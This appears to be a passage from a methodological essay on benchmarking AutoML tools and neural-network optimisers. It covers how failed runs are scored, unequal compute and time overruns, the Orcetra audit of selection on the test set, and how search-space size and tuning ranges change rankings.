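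| Budget (minutes) | Completed: TPOT | Completed: Auto-WEKA | Plain mean: TPOT | Plain mean: Auto-WEKA | Weighted mean: TPOT | Weighted mean: Auto-WEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 86% | 0.890 | 0.842 | 0.383 | 0.724 |
| 30 | 59% | 89% | 0.878 | 0.839 | 0.518 | 0.747 |
| 60 | 70% | 89% | 0.885 | 0.835 | 0.620 | 0.743 |
| 240 | 89% | 92% | 0.888 | 0.838 | 0.790 | 0.771 |

(The completion rates come from dividing the weighted mean by the plain mean.)

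By the weighted mean, which counts failures against a tool, Auto-WEKA is far ahead at 10 minutes and TPOT is slightly ahead at 240. By the plain mean, which leaves failures out, TPOT leads by about 0.05 at both times, so the ranking doesn't reverse. Even the plain mean doesn't show which tool builds better models, because at 10 minutes TPOT's average covers half as many datasets as Auto-WEKA's.

Zero is also an extreme value for a failure. On a dataset with two equally common classes, a model that flags every case has an F1 of 0.67 without having learned anything. Suppose each failed dataset instead receives some fixed value $f$. At 10 minutes the two means become

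$$\text{TPOT: } 0.383 + 0.57f, \qquad \text{Auto-WEKA: } 0.724 + 0.14f$$

and they are equal at $f \approx 0.79$. Recipe, the weakest tool in the study, averaged only 0.76 on the datasets it completed, so a simple fallback would probably not reach 0.79. Auto-WEKA's lead at 10 minutes therefore survives most reasonable choices. At 60 minutes the break-even value drops to 0.65, and at 240 minutes TPOT leads whatever the value. With zeros, TPOT overtakes Auto-WEKA somewhere between 60 and 240 minutes. With $f = 0.7$, it does so between 30 and 60.

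In AutoMLBench, the top-ranked tool also depends on which mean is used. At every budget, either TPOT or ATM has the highest plain mean, while a version of auto-sklearn has the highest weighted mean. Auto-sklearn completed 99 of the 100 datasets.

Eldeeb and colleagues seem to have left failed runs out of their significance tests. Comparing TPOT with Auto-WEKA at 10 minutes, they report a p-value of 0.06. If they had counted TPOT's failures as zeros, Auto-WEKA would have won more than 40 datasets by huge margins, and the p-value would have been close to zero. TPOT does significantly better at 60 and 240 minutes, but those tests presumably cover only datasets that both tools completed.

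Their table of means also contains an error. It lists a weighted mean of 0.806 and a plain mean of 0.799 for SmartML without its ensemble at 10 minutes, but the formula can never produce a weighted mean above the plain one.

Zero scores are still in use. *iML* (2026), which compares AI agents that build models, lists failed attempts as 0.00.

### How late a run may finish

The deadline determines which runs count as failures. AutoMLBench's 10% tolerance allows one extra minute on a 10-minute run and 24 on a four-hour run. At both of its budgets, AMLB allows an extra hour for loading data, making predictions and cleaning up, but doesn't include it in the time limit it gives the tools. A tool that takes 75 minutes with a one-hour budget therefore fails in AutoMLBench but succeeds in AMLB.

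This difference probably affects TPOT more than most tools. Campero Jurado and colleagues found that it often exceeded its time limit, so some of its failed 10-minute runs in AutoMLBench may have needed only a few more minutes.

### Filling in a baseline

AMLB replaces each missing result with the score of a constant predictor, a model that gives the same answer for every row. For classification, the answer is the share of each class in the training data, and for regression, it is the average of the target. On a two-class problem, this always gives an AUC of 0.5. AMLB fills in the missing folds, averages the scores from all ten, and then ranks the tools on the dataset.

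The way failed runs are scored matters, for example, in two of AMLB's one-hour results. GAMA failed on two of ten folds of sylvine, a dataset with about 5,000 rows. FLAML failed on nine of ten folds of guillermo, which has 20,000 rows and more than 4,000 columns.

| Treatment of failed folds | GAMA on sylvine (AUC) | FLAML on guillermo (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Fill in the random forest's average | 0.991 | 0.905 |
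| Fill in the constant predictor | 0.894 | 0.542 |

If failed folds are ignored, GAMA has the best score of any tool on sylvine, and FLAML has the second best on guillermo, ahead of AutoGluon's 0.914. If failed folds are given the constant predictor's score, both tools drop to last place, behind even the plain random forest. That seems fair for FLAML, which produced a model in only one of ten attempts and beat AutoGluon on that fold by less than the usual variation between folds. It is harder to defend for GAMA, which ranks last because of two crashes despite excellent results on the other eight folds.

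A single failed fold often puts a tool in last place. It lowers an AUC of 0.90 by about 0.04, while all the tools on the sylvine dataset are within 0.005 of one another if failures are ignored. Mean ranks limit the effect of a failure, because a tool can't rank below last on a dataset however low its score.

Gijsbers and colleagues considered giving failed runs the score of a random forest, which a tool could realistically keep as a fallback. They rejected this for two reasons. Training the forest takes considerable time on large datasets, so a tool that crashed would get credit for a model that a reliable tool has to use part of its time budget to train. Many crashes also end the whole program, so a fallback inside the tool would be lost too. They use the score of a constant predictor instead. They acknowledge that this is very harsh, but think it is fairer to the reliable tools and hope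 it will encourage developers to make their software more robust.

Few users would settle for a constant predictor after a crash, since they can rerun the tool on a machine with more memory or train a random forest in a few lines of code. AMLB's penalty makes more sense for a company that retrains its models overnight with nobody watching.

AMLB also made one exception to its rule. The AutoGluon preset with limited prediction time crashed on some one-hour tasks because of a bug that its developers later fixed. Gijsbers and colleagues replaced those failures with the results of AutoGluon's ordinary high-quality preset, after checking that the repaired version performed about the same. This probably gives a better estimate of what the current software can do. They made no such replacement for MLJAR's three recurring errors, so MLJAR's mean rank includes the full penalty for them.

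Campero Jurado and colleagues kept the constant predictor as the substitute for failed runs in their study of shorter budgets, and they attribute the changes in TPOT's results between budgets mainly to these filled-in values. The substitution also distorted their measurements of prediction speed. FEDOT failed on many large datasets and appeared faster than it was, because a constant predictor makes predictions almost instantly.

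*TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of models for biomedical tables, ranks every failure below all successful models on the same dataset instead of assigning a substitute score. Failures are tied, and each model's completion rate is reported next to its performance. Only 95 of the 4,072 results (2.3%) were incomplete, so the rule has much less influence there than it would in AutoMLBench.

Another option is to report a range. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), which is about inferring causes from data, fills in missing results once with the best case and once with the worst. Its authors expect the truth to be closer to the worst case, because results tend to be missing on hard problems. If missing F1 scores in AutoMLBench were replaced first with 0 and then with 1, TPOT's mean at 10 minutes would be between 0.38 and 0.95 and Auto-WEKA's between 0.72 and 0.86.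 At 240 minutes the ranges narrow to 0.79–0.90 and 0.77–0.85, but they still overlap.

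## Whether each tool gets the same compute

The experimenter gives each tool a time budget, but how much computing the tool does depends on when it actually stops and how many processors it has. With a one-hour budget, one tool might run for 75 minutes on 8 processors and use 10 processor-hours, while another runs for 55 minutes on 4 processors and uses 3.7. If the longer run scores higher, nobody can tell whether that tool has a better search method or scored higher because it did more computing.

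### Why tools run past their budgets

Microsoft's *Getting Started* shows how to give FLAML a 60-second limit with `time_budget=60`. The limit covers FLAML's search but not the final training of the chosen model, so the whole run usually takes somewhat longer than 60 seconds.

Overruns get larger when a tool checks the time only between pipelines. If each pipeline takes 25 seconds, a tool with a 60-second budget starts pipelines at 0, 25 and 50 seconds and finishes the last one at 75. If it then spends 30 seconds retraining the best pipeline on all the training data, the run lasts 105 seconds. Pipelines take longer on large tables, so the possible overrun is greatest there.

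A tool can avoid this by estimating how long a model will take to train before starting it. As Erickson and colleagues describe, AutoGluon divides its time equally between its stacking layers and moves on to the next layer when a model's estimated training time exceeds the time left for the current one. It also saves each model as soon as it is trained, so it has something to return when time runs out. Similarly, AMLB's random forest baseline grows ten trees at a time and stops when it estimates that ten more would take it past 90% of the time limit.

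Processor time is harder to control than clock time, because experimenters often run several datasets at once on one machine. Suppose two runs share 8 processor cores, one with 8 threads and the other with 24. If the operating system gives every thread an equal share, the first run gets the equivalent of 2 cores and the second gets 6. On a busy machine, a tool that stops at the deadline also completes fewer pipelines, while a tool that finishes whatever it has started takes longer.

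### Time used in published benchmarks

AMLB avoids crowding by renting identical cloud machines with 8 virtual CPUs each. It also sets how many processors and how much memory each tool may use. Some tools ignore those settings, but they can't use more than the machine has.

This gives every tool the same processors, but the tools don't necessarily use them equally well. AutoGluon trains one model at a time and lets each model spread its work over the cores, because training several models in parallel often exhausts the memory on large datasets. Gijsbers and colleagues expect that tools with better parallelism could gain a larger advantage on machines with 50 or 100 processors, so AMLB's ranking applies to modest hardware.

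AMLB controls time less strictly. Some tools never ran more than a few minutes over the limit, others regularly did, and several consistently stopped far short of it. AMLB allows an extra hour for loading and cleaning up, so a model that finishes late but within that hour still counts in full. With a one-hour limit, a tool could in principle keep its score after running twice as long as one that stopped on time. With a four-hour limit, it could run only 25% longer.

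Erickson and colleagues reported actual average training times when they introduced AutoGluon in 2020. They used the 39 datasets from AMLB's first version and 11 competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests for data scientists. The averages cover only the datasets on which every tool succeeded.

| Average minutes used | AMLB data, 1-hour limit | AMLB data, 4-hour limit | Kaggle data, 4-hour limit |
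|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon | 57 | 201 | 202 |
| H2O AutoML | 58 | 220 | 227 |
| auto-sklearn | 60 | 240 | 240 |
| Auto-WEKA | 62 | 244 | 221 |
| TPOT | 67 | 235 | 380 |
| GCP-Tables | 90 | 195 | 222 |

On the Kaggle data, TPOT used 380 minutes, although the limit was 240. Its mean rank was slightly better than auto-sklearn's (3.71 against 3.86), but auto-sklearn kept exactly to the limit. TPOT's extra 140 minutes could easily account for a difference that small. The differences in time do not put AutoGluon's first place in doubt, because AutoGluon used less time than any other tool, and correcting for TPOT's overruns could only increase AutoGluon's lead over it.

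GCP-Tables, a commercial Google service, ran on at least 92 servers at once, while each of the other tools had a single machine. With a one-hour limit, it came second on the AMLB data, beating AutoGluon on 6 datasets and losing to it on 20. Its rank is weak evidence of the quality of its search, because 92 servers running for 90 minutes use 138 server-hours. Erickson and colleagues ran GCP-Tables on only one split of each of the 39 datasets, because four-hour runs on all ten splits would have cost more than $30,000.

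A tool that stops early, unlike one that overruns, had the same time available as its rivals. Campero Jurado and colleagues tested AutoGluon's fast medium-quality preset with early stopping and a 30-minute limit. It typically stopped soon after 10 minutes and still did better than FLAML, TPOT and FEDOT. A ranking by score alone doesn't reflect the time it saved.

Some earlier studies set different budgets for different tools. Gijsbers and colleagues cite a study on predicting protein abundance in which Ferreira and colleagues limited H2O AutoML to six hours, GAMA to one hour, and TPOT to 1,000 generations of 250 pipelines. TPOT's limit comes to about 250,000 pipelines, which would take almost three days on a single processor at one second each. Comparing tools wasn't the study's main purpose, but Ferreira and colleagues gave no reason for such different budgets. In another study that Gijsbers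 and colleagues discuss, Zöller and Huber gave one group of tools 325 trials each and another group one hour each. Limiting trials makes the results depend less on the speed of the machine, but it favours tools that try slow models.

### How Orcetra won 57% of the datasets

Orcetra, the small tool that roughly matched FLAML and AutoGluon in the 60-second comparison described earlier, had at first seemed to beat both easily. Its developers then audited their own comparison and, in August 2026, published what had gone wrong.

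The original comparison used 513 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, with 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. With a nominal budget of 60 seconds, Orcetra won on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, and 10.3% were ties. Some datasets were versions of the same underlying data, but keeping only one version of each left Orcetra's share almost unchanged at 57.4%. In an earlier comparison with FLAML alone, at 30 seconds, Orcetra won on 78.4% of the datasets and FLAML on 14.6%.

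The tools used very different amounts of time. Orcetra checked its deadline only between models, and its median run took 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Orcetra used more than twice its budget on half the datasets, and its longest run took 1,351 seconds. FLAML also ran past 60 seconds on every dataset, and once took 689. The developers now recommend publishing the actual times, and consider the compute unequal if the median times differ by more than a few percent.

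The developers made the inequality worse by running four datasets at a time on a machine with 20 cores, where every model tried to use all 20. They later added an ensemble step to Orcetra and reran all three tools on the 131 regression datasets. Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, while AutoGluon's fell from 44 to 28. The ensemble did not cause this change, because Orcetra never selected it. Orcetra's own score was identical on 117 datasets, better on 3 and worse on 11, but AutoGluon scored worse on 88 datasets and FLAML on 59. Orcetra's median time also rose from 97 to 146 seconds, which suggests that the machine was busier during the second run. The busier machine therefore probably gave Orcetra 21 extra wins without improving its models.

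To compare the tools at closer run times, the developers selected the datasets on which Orcetra had taken no longer than FLAML. Orcetra's win rate was 49.4% on those 174 datasets and 44.4% on the 63 where it had taken no longer than either rival. These figures are only a rough guide, since Orcetra tends to finish quickly on easy datasets.

### Choosing a model by its test score

Orcetra had another advantage because it scored every model on the test data and reported the best score. FLAML and AutoGluon chose their models without the test data and used it once, at the end. Choosing a model by its test score inflates that score because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

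There is a limit to how much luck can contribute. Suppose a tool tries $K$ models that all have the same true accuracy $\mu$, and that model $k$ scores $\mu + \varepsilon_k$ on the test data, where the error $\varepsilon_k$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The inflation is the expected value of the largest error. For any positive number $a$,

$$e^{a\,\mathbb{E}[\max_k \varepsilon_k]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{a \max_k \varepsilon_k}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{a\varepsilon_k}\right] \;=\; K e^{a^2\sigma^2/2}$$

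The first step is Jensen's inequality, which applies because the exponential function curves upwards. The second holds because the largest term of a sum of positive numbers can't exceed the whole sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $a$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_k \varepsilon_k] \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{a} + \frac{a\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $a = \sqrt{2\ln K}/\sigma$, and its value there is the bound:

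$$\mathbb{E}[\max_k \varepsilon_k] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln K}$$

For a model with accuracy $p$ on $m$ test rows, $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. The mean accuracy in the Orcetra comparison was 0.749 and the median classification dataset had 6,000 test rows, so $\sigma = \sqrt{0.749 \times 0.251/6000} = 0.0056$, or 0.56 percentage points. The developers assumed about 40 models per search, so the bound is $0.56 \times \sqrt{2\ln 40} = 0.56 \times 2.72$, or about 1.5 points. When they calculated the bound separately for each dataset, it averaged 1.30 points.

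That is large compared with the margins that decided the comparison. Orcetra's median lead over its better rival on the classification datasets was only 0.10 points. On 78% of those datasets, the gap between Orcetra and that rival, in either direction, was smaller than the bound. The original lead over FLAML had a p-value of about $10^{-45}$, but a bias that consistently favours one tool across datasets can also produce a tiny p-value.

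The developers later measured a much smaller inflation, an average of 0.27 points, mainly because all the models share the same test rows. Only the rows on which the models disagree can make one look better than the rest. If two models are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 4% of the 6,000 rows, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.04/6000}$, or 0.26 points. It would be 0.79 points if their errors were independent. With 40 models that differ this little from one another, the bound falls from 1.5 points to 0.5.

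Real models also differ in true accuracy, and a clearly better one tends to win on both validation and test data. Choosing by test score gained nothing on two thirds of the 79 classification datasets in this measurement, but it gained 3.25 points on one. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since the bound compares the luckiest model with an average one, while the developers compared the model chosen by test score with the one validation data would have picked.

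### The corrected comparison

For a fairer comparison, the developers reran a random sample of the datasets with the same nominal limit of 60 seconds. They gave each run five cores of its own and put Orcetra's search in a separate process that another program could kill if it ran too long. Orcetra now set aside a fifth of its training data for validation, picked the model with the best validation score, retrained it on all the training data and used the test data once.

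| Share of the 143 rerun datasets | Orcetra | AutoGluon | FLAML | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 59.4% | 19.6% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Corrected comparison | 34.3% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 10.5% |

Orcetra's win rate fell by 25 percentage points, and its remaining head-to-head leads over FLAML (p = 0.39) and AutoGluon (p = 0.66) could easily be due to chance. The budgets still aren't quite equal. Orcetra's median run took 72 seconds, its search ran past 60 seconds on every dataset, and one search ran for 185 seconds without being stopped.

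The developers scored the same Orcetra searches in three ways on 104 datasets to find out how much of the fall came from selection on the test set. They kept the other tools' scores fixed.

| How Orcetra's model was chosen and trained | Orcetra | AutoGluon | FLAML | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best test score | 37.5% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 8.7% |
| Best validation score | 32.7% | 27.9% | 31.7% | 7.7% |
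| Best validation score, then retrained on all training data | 40.4% | 21.2% | 29.8% | 8.7% |

The top two rows differ only in how Orcetra chose its model. Choosing by test score raised its result by 4.8 points, or five datasets out of 104. Retraining on all the training data then added eight datasets, more than Orcetra had lost when it stopped choosing by test score. FLAML and AutoGluon also train on all the training data, so the last row is the fair comparison.

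Because selection on the test set accounts for so little of the 25-point fall, the developers attribute most of the rest to unequal compute. The regression rerun supports this explanation, because a busier machine changed the result while Orcetra's models stayed almost the same. FLAML's rise from 11.2% to 28.0% once every run had its own cores also supports it.

However, the 4.8-point figure may be too low, because the corrected searches tried a median of only 16 models and the original searches may have tried more. The calculation also left out most of Orcetra's fixed pool of standard models, which the original comparison also scored on the test data.

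The 30-second comparison with FLAML is harder to explain. The developers ran it one dataset at a time, so there was no crowding. The median times were almost equal, at 30.0 seconds for Orcetra and 31.3 for FLAML, yet Orcetra won 78.4% of the datasets. The developers take this as evidence that selection on the test set mattered, but an effect of five datasets in 104 is much too small to produce such a lead. Longer searches may have increased the bias, or Orcetra may be better than FLAML at 30 seconds. A corrected 30-second run could distinguish these explanations, but the rerun covered only the 60-second budget.

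The corrected win rates are imprecise. With 143 datasets, the standard error of Orcetra's 34.3% is about 4 points, and the comparison used only one split per dataset. If the 143 include the 104 datasets in the scoring test, Orcetra won 42 of the 104 but only 7 of the other 39, so its win rate depends heavily on which datasets are in the sample. The August write-up also has only placeholders for the charts of corrected results, labelled as pending because the run was still in progress.

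AutoGluon would probably do better with its neural network, which was missing because the developers hadn't installed some optional software. The size of the compute effect is also specific to this case, because it comes from one tool with an unusually loose deadline on one crowded machine. Giving each run its own machine, as AMLB does, removes the crowding, but a benchmark still has to record how long each tool actually ran.

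## How the size of the search space changes the ranking

A larger search space can contain better pipelines, but a tool with time for only 50 trials covers a smaller fraction of it. A small space can therefore give better results with few trials and worse results with many.

### Better pipelines against thinner coverage

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for random search, where every trial is an independent draw. If a share $q$ of the pipelines in a space are good, each trial misses them with probability $1-q$. The chance that $K$ trials find at least one good pipeline is

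$$1-(1-q)^K$$

Suppose 10% of the pipelines in a small space are good and score 0.88, while 3% of those in a large space are good and score 0.90. All other pipelines score 0.84. The expected best scores after $K$ trials are then

$$\text{small: } 0.84 + 0.04\,(1-0.90^K), \qquad \text{large: } 0.84 + 0.06\,(1-0.97^K)$$

| Trials | Chance of a good pipeline: small | Chance of a good pipeline: large | Expected score: small | Expected score: large |
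|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 0.866 | 0.856 |
| 20 | 88% | 46% | 0.875 | 0.867 |
| 35 | 97% | 66% | 0.879 | 0.879 |
| 100 | over 99% | 95% | 0.880 | 0.897 |

The large space catches up with the small one after about 35 trials, so the ranking can reverse as the time budget grows. The ranking also depends on the dataset, because trials take longer on some datasets than on others. In 30 minutes, a tool can run 100 trials that take 18 seconds each but only 10 that take three minutes. The large space would therefore win on a dataset with short trials, and the small space on one with long trials.

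A larger search space helps only if it adds something better than the existing options. If a developer adds 20 algorithms that never beat the existing ones, $q$ falls and the best possible score stays the same.

Most tools use earlier results to choose the next pipeline, and this matters more when the search space is large. *NEVIS'22* (2022), a benchmark of computer vision tasks, compares a space of two hyperparameters with a space of seven, using 20 or 40 trials. The larger space gave lower errors for the same number of training steps per trial, although its best settings were harder to find and its trials used much more computing. Bayesian optimisation mostly beat random search in the larger space but was not clearly different from it in the smaller one. An experimenter who tested only the smaller space could have concluded that the search method hardly matters.

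### AutoMLBench's test with three classifiers

Eldeeb and colleagues tested a smaller search space on auto-sklearn, TPOT and ATM, the tools in AutoMLBench that let users restrict it. With a 30-minute time limit, they compared each tool's full list of classifiers with only three: support vector machines, random forests and single decision trees. (A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them.) As before, they treated differences in F1 below one percentage point as ties.

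| Datasets | auto-sklearn | TPOT | ATM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full space better (average gain) | 28 (3.3 points) | 21 (9.6 points) | 15 (9.3 points) |
| Tie | 50 | 18 | 22 |
| Small space better (average gain) | 21 (5.9 points) | 6 (8.8 points) | 17 (4.0 points) |
| Only the full space gave a result | not given | 23 | 10 |
| Only the small space gave a result | not given | 20 | 19 |
| Wilcoxon test | not significant | p = 0.003 | not significant |

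Only TPOT showed a significant difference between search spaces, and it performed better with its full space. Multiplying the counts by the average gains, with ties counted as zero, gives the full space a lead of about 3.3 points per dataset.

For the other two tools, which search space is better depends on the measure. Auto-sklearn did better on more datasets with its full space, but its average score was about 0.3 points higher with the small one. ATM did better on slightly more datasets with its small space, but its average score was about 1.3 points higher with the full one.

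ATM's average also leaves out the datasets on which it failed with one of the spaces. ATM finished nine more datasets with the small space than with the full one. If failures counted as zero and the scores on those datasets were typical, the small space would lead by roughly 7 points. TPOT's failures are weak evidence about either space. It finished 68 datasets with the full space and 65 with the small one, but only about 59 in AutoMLBench's main 30-minute results, so its counts can easily differ by a few datasets between runs.

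A likely reason for TPOT's loss is that the small space excluded the classifier TPOT returned most often, gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. ATM most often returned a decision tree, which the small space still included. The effect of a smaller space may therefore depend more on which algorithms it excludes than on how many. Auto-sklearn fits this explanation less well, because it most often returned a random forest without the warm start but gradient boosting with it.

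Eldeeb and colleagues conclude that a carefully selected small search space can perform comparably to the full one in auto-sklearn and ATM. This is truer on average than on individual datasets, since auto-sklearn's scores differed by more than a point between the two spaces on 49 of 99 datasets.

The choice of the three classifiers also favours the small space. They were the top performers on the same 100 datasets used for the comparison, whereas a user with a new dataset would have to choose classifiers based on results from other data. The advantage is probably modest, because the same three classifiers were used for all 100 datasets. TPOT's result is more convincing because the full space won despite this advantage, but the case for a small space in auto-sklearn and ATM is weaker.

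The experiment covers only one budget, so it can't show at what budget one search space overtakes the other. It also covers only one short list. An equally short list with gradient boosting in place of the single decision tree might have worked better for TPOT.

### An earlier study with three budgets

Eldeeb and Eldallal (2019), in *AutoML*, had already run a similar experiment with the same three tools on 20 datasets, at 10, 30 and 60 minutes. They repeated each run three times and compared the full search space with one limited to the same three classifiers and with each of those classifiers alone.

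Averaged over the runs that finished, TPOT's scores seem to follow the predicted pattern. The small space scores higher at 10 minutes, the two are almost level at 30, and the full space scores higher at 60. But more runs finished with the full space, so the averages for the two spaces don't cover the same set of runs.

| TPOT's budget (minutes) | Finished runs out of 60: small | Finished runs out of 60: full | Mean F1: small | Mean F1: full | Failures as zero: small | Failures as zero: full |
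|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 35 | 0.814 | 0.788 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 31 | 45 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 39 | 53 | 0.785 | 0.814 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

If failures count as zero, the full space leads at every budget. A space with fewer algorithms doesn't necessarily have quicker trials. The small space's failures may be due to support vector machines, which train slowly on tables with many rows, and the largest table had more than a million.

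Auto-sklearn finished all its runs, so its averages are easier to compare. Its full space led the small one at every budget, by 0.004 at 10 minutes and by 0.010 at both 30 and 60.

Eldeeb and Eldallal write in their discussion of auto-sklearn that the full space's advantage over three classifiers was significant only for ATM at 10 minutes. Their own table of tests lists four significant results, all in favour of the full space:

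- auto-sklearn at 30 minutes (p = 0.025)
- TPOT at 30 minutes (p = 0.013)
- TPOT at 60 minutes (p = 0.005)
- ATM at 10 minutes (p = 0.001)

The ATM result is the least reliable. ATM finished only 16 runs at 10 minutes with the small space. The table gives 68 for the full space, which is more than the 60 runs that 20 datasets with three runs each allow.

Restricting auto-sklearn to a single classifier lowered its F1 by about 5 points on average. That figure averages the runs with only a random forest, only a decision tree and only a support vector machine, so it is the drop to expect from picking one of the three at random. Eldeeb and Eldallal take it as evidence that a tool shouldn't first pick an algorithm and then tune it, but a tool that picked the right one for each dataset would lose less.

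### Why a tool's win can't be credited to its search method

The worked example uses random search in both spaces, but one space gives the better result after 10 trials and the other after 100. If the two spaces belonged to different tools, a reader might wrongly credit the winner's search method.

Gijsbers and colleagues write that separating such causes in AMLB would essentially require rebuilding every tool on a shared set of algorithms. They consider this valuable for research, but the rebuilt tools would no longer resemble the software people use. It is more practical to vary one part of a single tool, as the experiments with three classifiers do.

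Zöller and Huber (2019), in *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks*, came closer to isolating the effect of the search method. They gave eight methods the same space of 13 classifiers and 58 hyperparameters and allowed each method 325 trials per dataset. On the 114 datasets without missing values, all the methods except grid search performed similarly, with average differences in accuracy below 1.9 percentage points per dataset.

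Random search had the third-best mean rank, 3.92. Hyperopt, a Bayesian method, came first with 1.74 and beat random search on 87% of the datasets, but usually by a small margin. SMAC, the Bayesian method inside auto-sklearn, beat random search on 56% and lost on 38%. These results may understate how well a good method can do with less time, because preliminary tests had shown that almost all searches stopped improving before 325 trials.

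Grid search did badly because it covered little of the search space. It works through every combination of preset values, and there were 6,206 combinations even with only two values for each continuous hyperparameter. It used up its 325 trials before reaching two of the 13 classifiers.

This shared space wasn't quite the same for every method. Some methods couldn't handle hyperparameters that apply only to certain classifiers, so they searched a flattened version of it. Others couldn't choose between classifiers, so Zöller and Huber gave them 25 trials for each of the 13 classifiers.

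Zöller and Huber compared complete tools, each with its own search space, for one hour on 73 datasets. The tools' overall averages were within 2.2 percentage points of one another, but their results on the same dataset differed by 6.7 points on average. That is more than three times the average difference between the search methods, although the datasets weren't the same.

One of their comparisons kept auto-sklearn's search space but replaced SMAC with random search. Auto-sklearn won on 80% of the datasets, a much larger margin than SMAC alone had over random search. But the random version also had no warm start or ensemble, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

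The search methods beat the complete tools on 48% of the datasets they shared, although they took an average of 12 minutes and the tools had an hour. Zöller and Huber suggest that the tools may have done worse because their search spaces were much larger, because overhead left time for fewer trials, or because they over-fit more. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Running the tools with only the search methods' 13 classifiers would test whether the size of the search space matters.

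### Tuning ranges in comparisons of neural-network optimisers

The same problem arises when researchers compare optimisers, the rules that adjust a neural network's weights after each batch of data. An optimiser has its own hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments. The experimenter defines the optimiser's search space by choosing which hyperparameters to tune and over what range.

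Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, used a mathematical relationship between optimisers to expose the effect of these ranges. The momentum method moves the weights $\theta$ along a running average $m_t$ of past gradients, the directions in which the loss rises fastest. Adam, a more general optimiser, also divides by a measure $v_t$ of the gradients' recent size. Apart from constant factors, the two rules are

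$$\text{momentum: } \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, m_t, \qquad \text{Adam: } \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are learning rates and $\epsilon$ is normally a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Setting $\alpha = \eta\epsilon$ turns Adam's step into

$$\frac{\eta\,\epsilon\, m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon} = \frac{\eta\, m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}/\epsilon + 1}$$

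As $\epsilon$ grows, the denominator approaches 1 and Adam becomes the momentum method. With enough tuning, Adam can therefore never do worse than momentum. If Adam does worse in an experiment, the tuning range was too narrow or there were too few trials.

Two influential studies had reported such results. Wilson and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and its schedule, Schneider and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, and both left $\epsilon$ at its default. Choi and colleagues reproduced part of each study and then widened the tuning ranges. In Wilson and colleagues' test on an image network, Adam's disadvantage disappeared and all four optimisers reached nearly the same error. In Schneider and colleagues' test, Adam went from behind momentum to ahead of it.

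The default value of $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, but the best values in Choi and colleagues' main experiments spanned ten orders of magnitude. One of their best image classifiers used an $\epsilon$ of 9,475, which few researchers would have included in a tuning range.

Wide ranges still have to be searched. Choi and colleagues ran preliminary experiments to choose suitable ranges for each optimiser and task, and they admit that they can't easily quantify the effort this took. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, instead looked for optimisers that work well for someone without such prior knowledge. The best optimiser for that person can differ from the best one when suitable ranges are already known.

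Dahl and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, measured the effect of the range directly. They gave each optimiser 20 trials on eight tasks and scored it from 0 to 1 by how many targets it reached and how quickly. AdamW is a widely used version of Adam, and NadamW is AdamW with a look-ahead step. The hyperparameter $\beta_1$ controls how long past gradients influence the updates.

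| Score by running time | $\beta_1$ tuned | $\beta_1$ fixed at 0.9 | Settings from a prepared list |
|---|---|---|---|
| NadamW | 0.850 | 0.600 | 0.836 |
| AdamW | 0.600 | 0.597 | 0.725 |
| Nesterov | 0 | 0 | 0.233 |
| Heavy ball | 0 | 0 | 0.231 |

NadamW is far ahead of AdamW when $\beta_1$ is tuned for both and about level when it is tuned for neither. A researcher who gave AdamW the prepared list and left NadamW's $\beta_1$ at its default would find AdamW ahead, 0.725 to 0.600. Dahl and colleagues also point out that reasonable-looking ranges could support a claim that either optimiser is better.

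Nesterov and heavy ball, two forms of the momentum method, illustrate the coverage problem. When Dahl and colleagues set the benchmark's targets using hundreds of trials, one or the other gave the best result on three of the eight tasks. With 20 trials drawn from wide ranges, neither reliably reached any of the targets. The prepared list helped because it left out most of the bad settings. However, it contained settings that had worked on at least one of the same eight tasks, which gave it an advantage similar to that of AutoMLBench's three classifiers.

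One solution is to treat the tuning range as part of the method. In the competition that *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses, entrants in one category supplied their own range and got five trials from it in each tuning study. An entrant who chooses too wide a range therefore gets a worse score.

### Retuned baselines in language-model training

Many papers since 2023 have presented optimisers that supposedly train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, traced much of this advantage to a badly tuned baseline. Several papers had used AdamW with a learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, a much larger model. Changing only that learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

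Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimisers separately. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. To measure speed, they divided the amount of text that AdamW needed to reach a given loss by the amount the other optimiser needed. The largest speed-up was 1.4, and it fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters.

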